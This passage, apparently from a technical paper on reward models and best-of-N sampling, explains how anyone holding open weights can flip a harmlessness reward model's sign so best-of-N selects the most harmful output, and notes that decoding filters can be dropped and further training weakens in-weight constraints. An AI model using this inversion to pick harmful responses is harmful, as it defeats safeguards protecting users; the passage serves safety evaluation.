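On a hosted service, the provider chooses the reward models, runs the selection and can hide the rejected candidates. If the developer publishes the weights, whoever runs the model makes those choices. The developer's list of criteria still influences how often the model writes each kind of response, but it doesn't bind anyone. Anyone who downloads the model and a harmlessness reward model can reverse the sign of the score, so that best-of-N returns the most harmful candidate. The worst-of-four column in the worked example shows this case, with a score of 0.14 for the IAMA model for four draws.

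A decoding filter offers no protection here, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. Any constraint has to be in the weights, and further training can weaken it even there, as it did in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. A developer who plans to release a model trained for several criteria should therefore measure its worst-of-N harmlessness as well as its best-of-N rewards, and limit diversity to criteria where a bad response does little damage.
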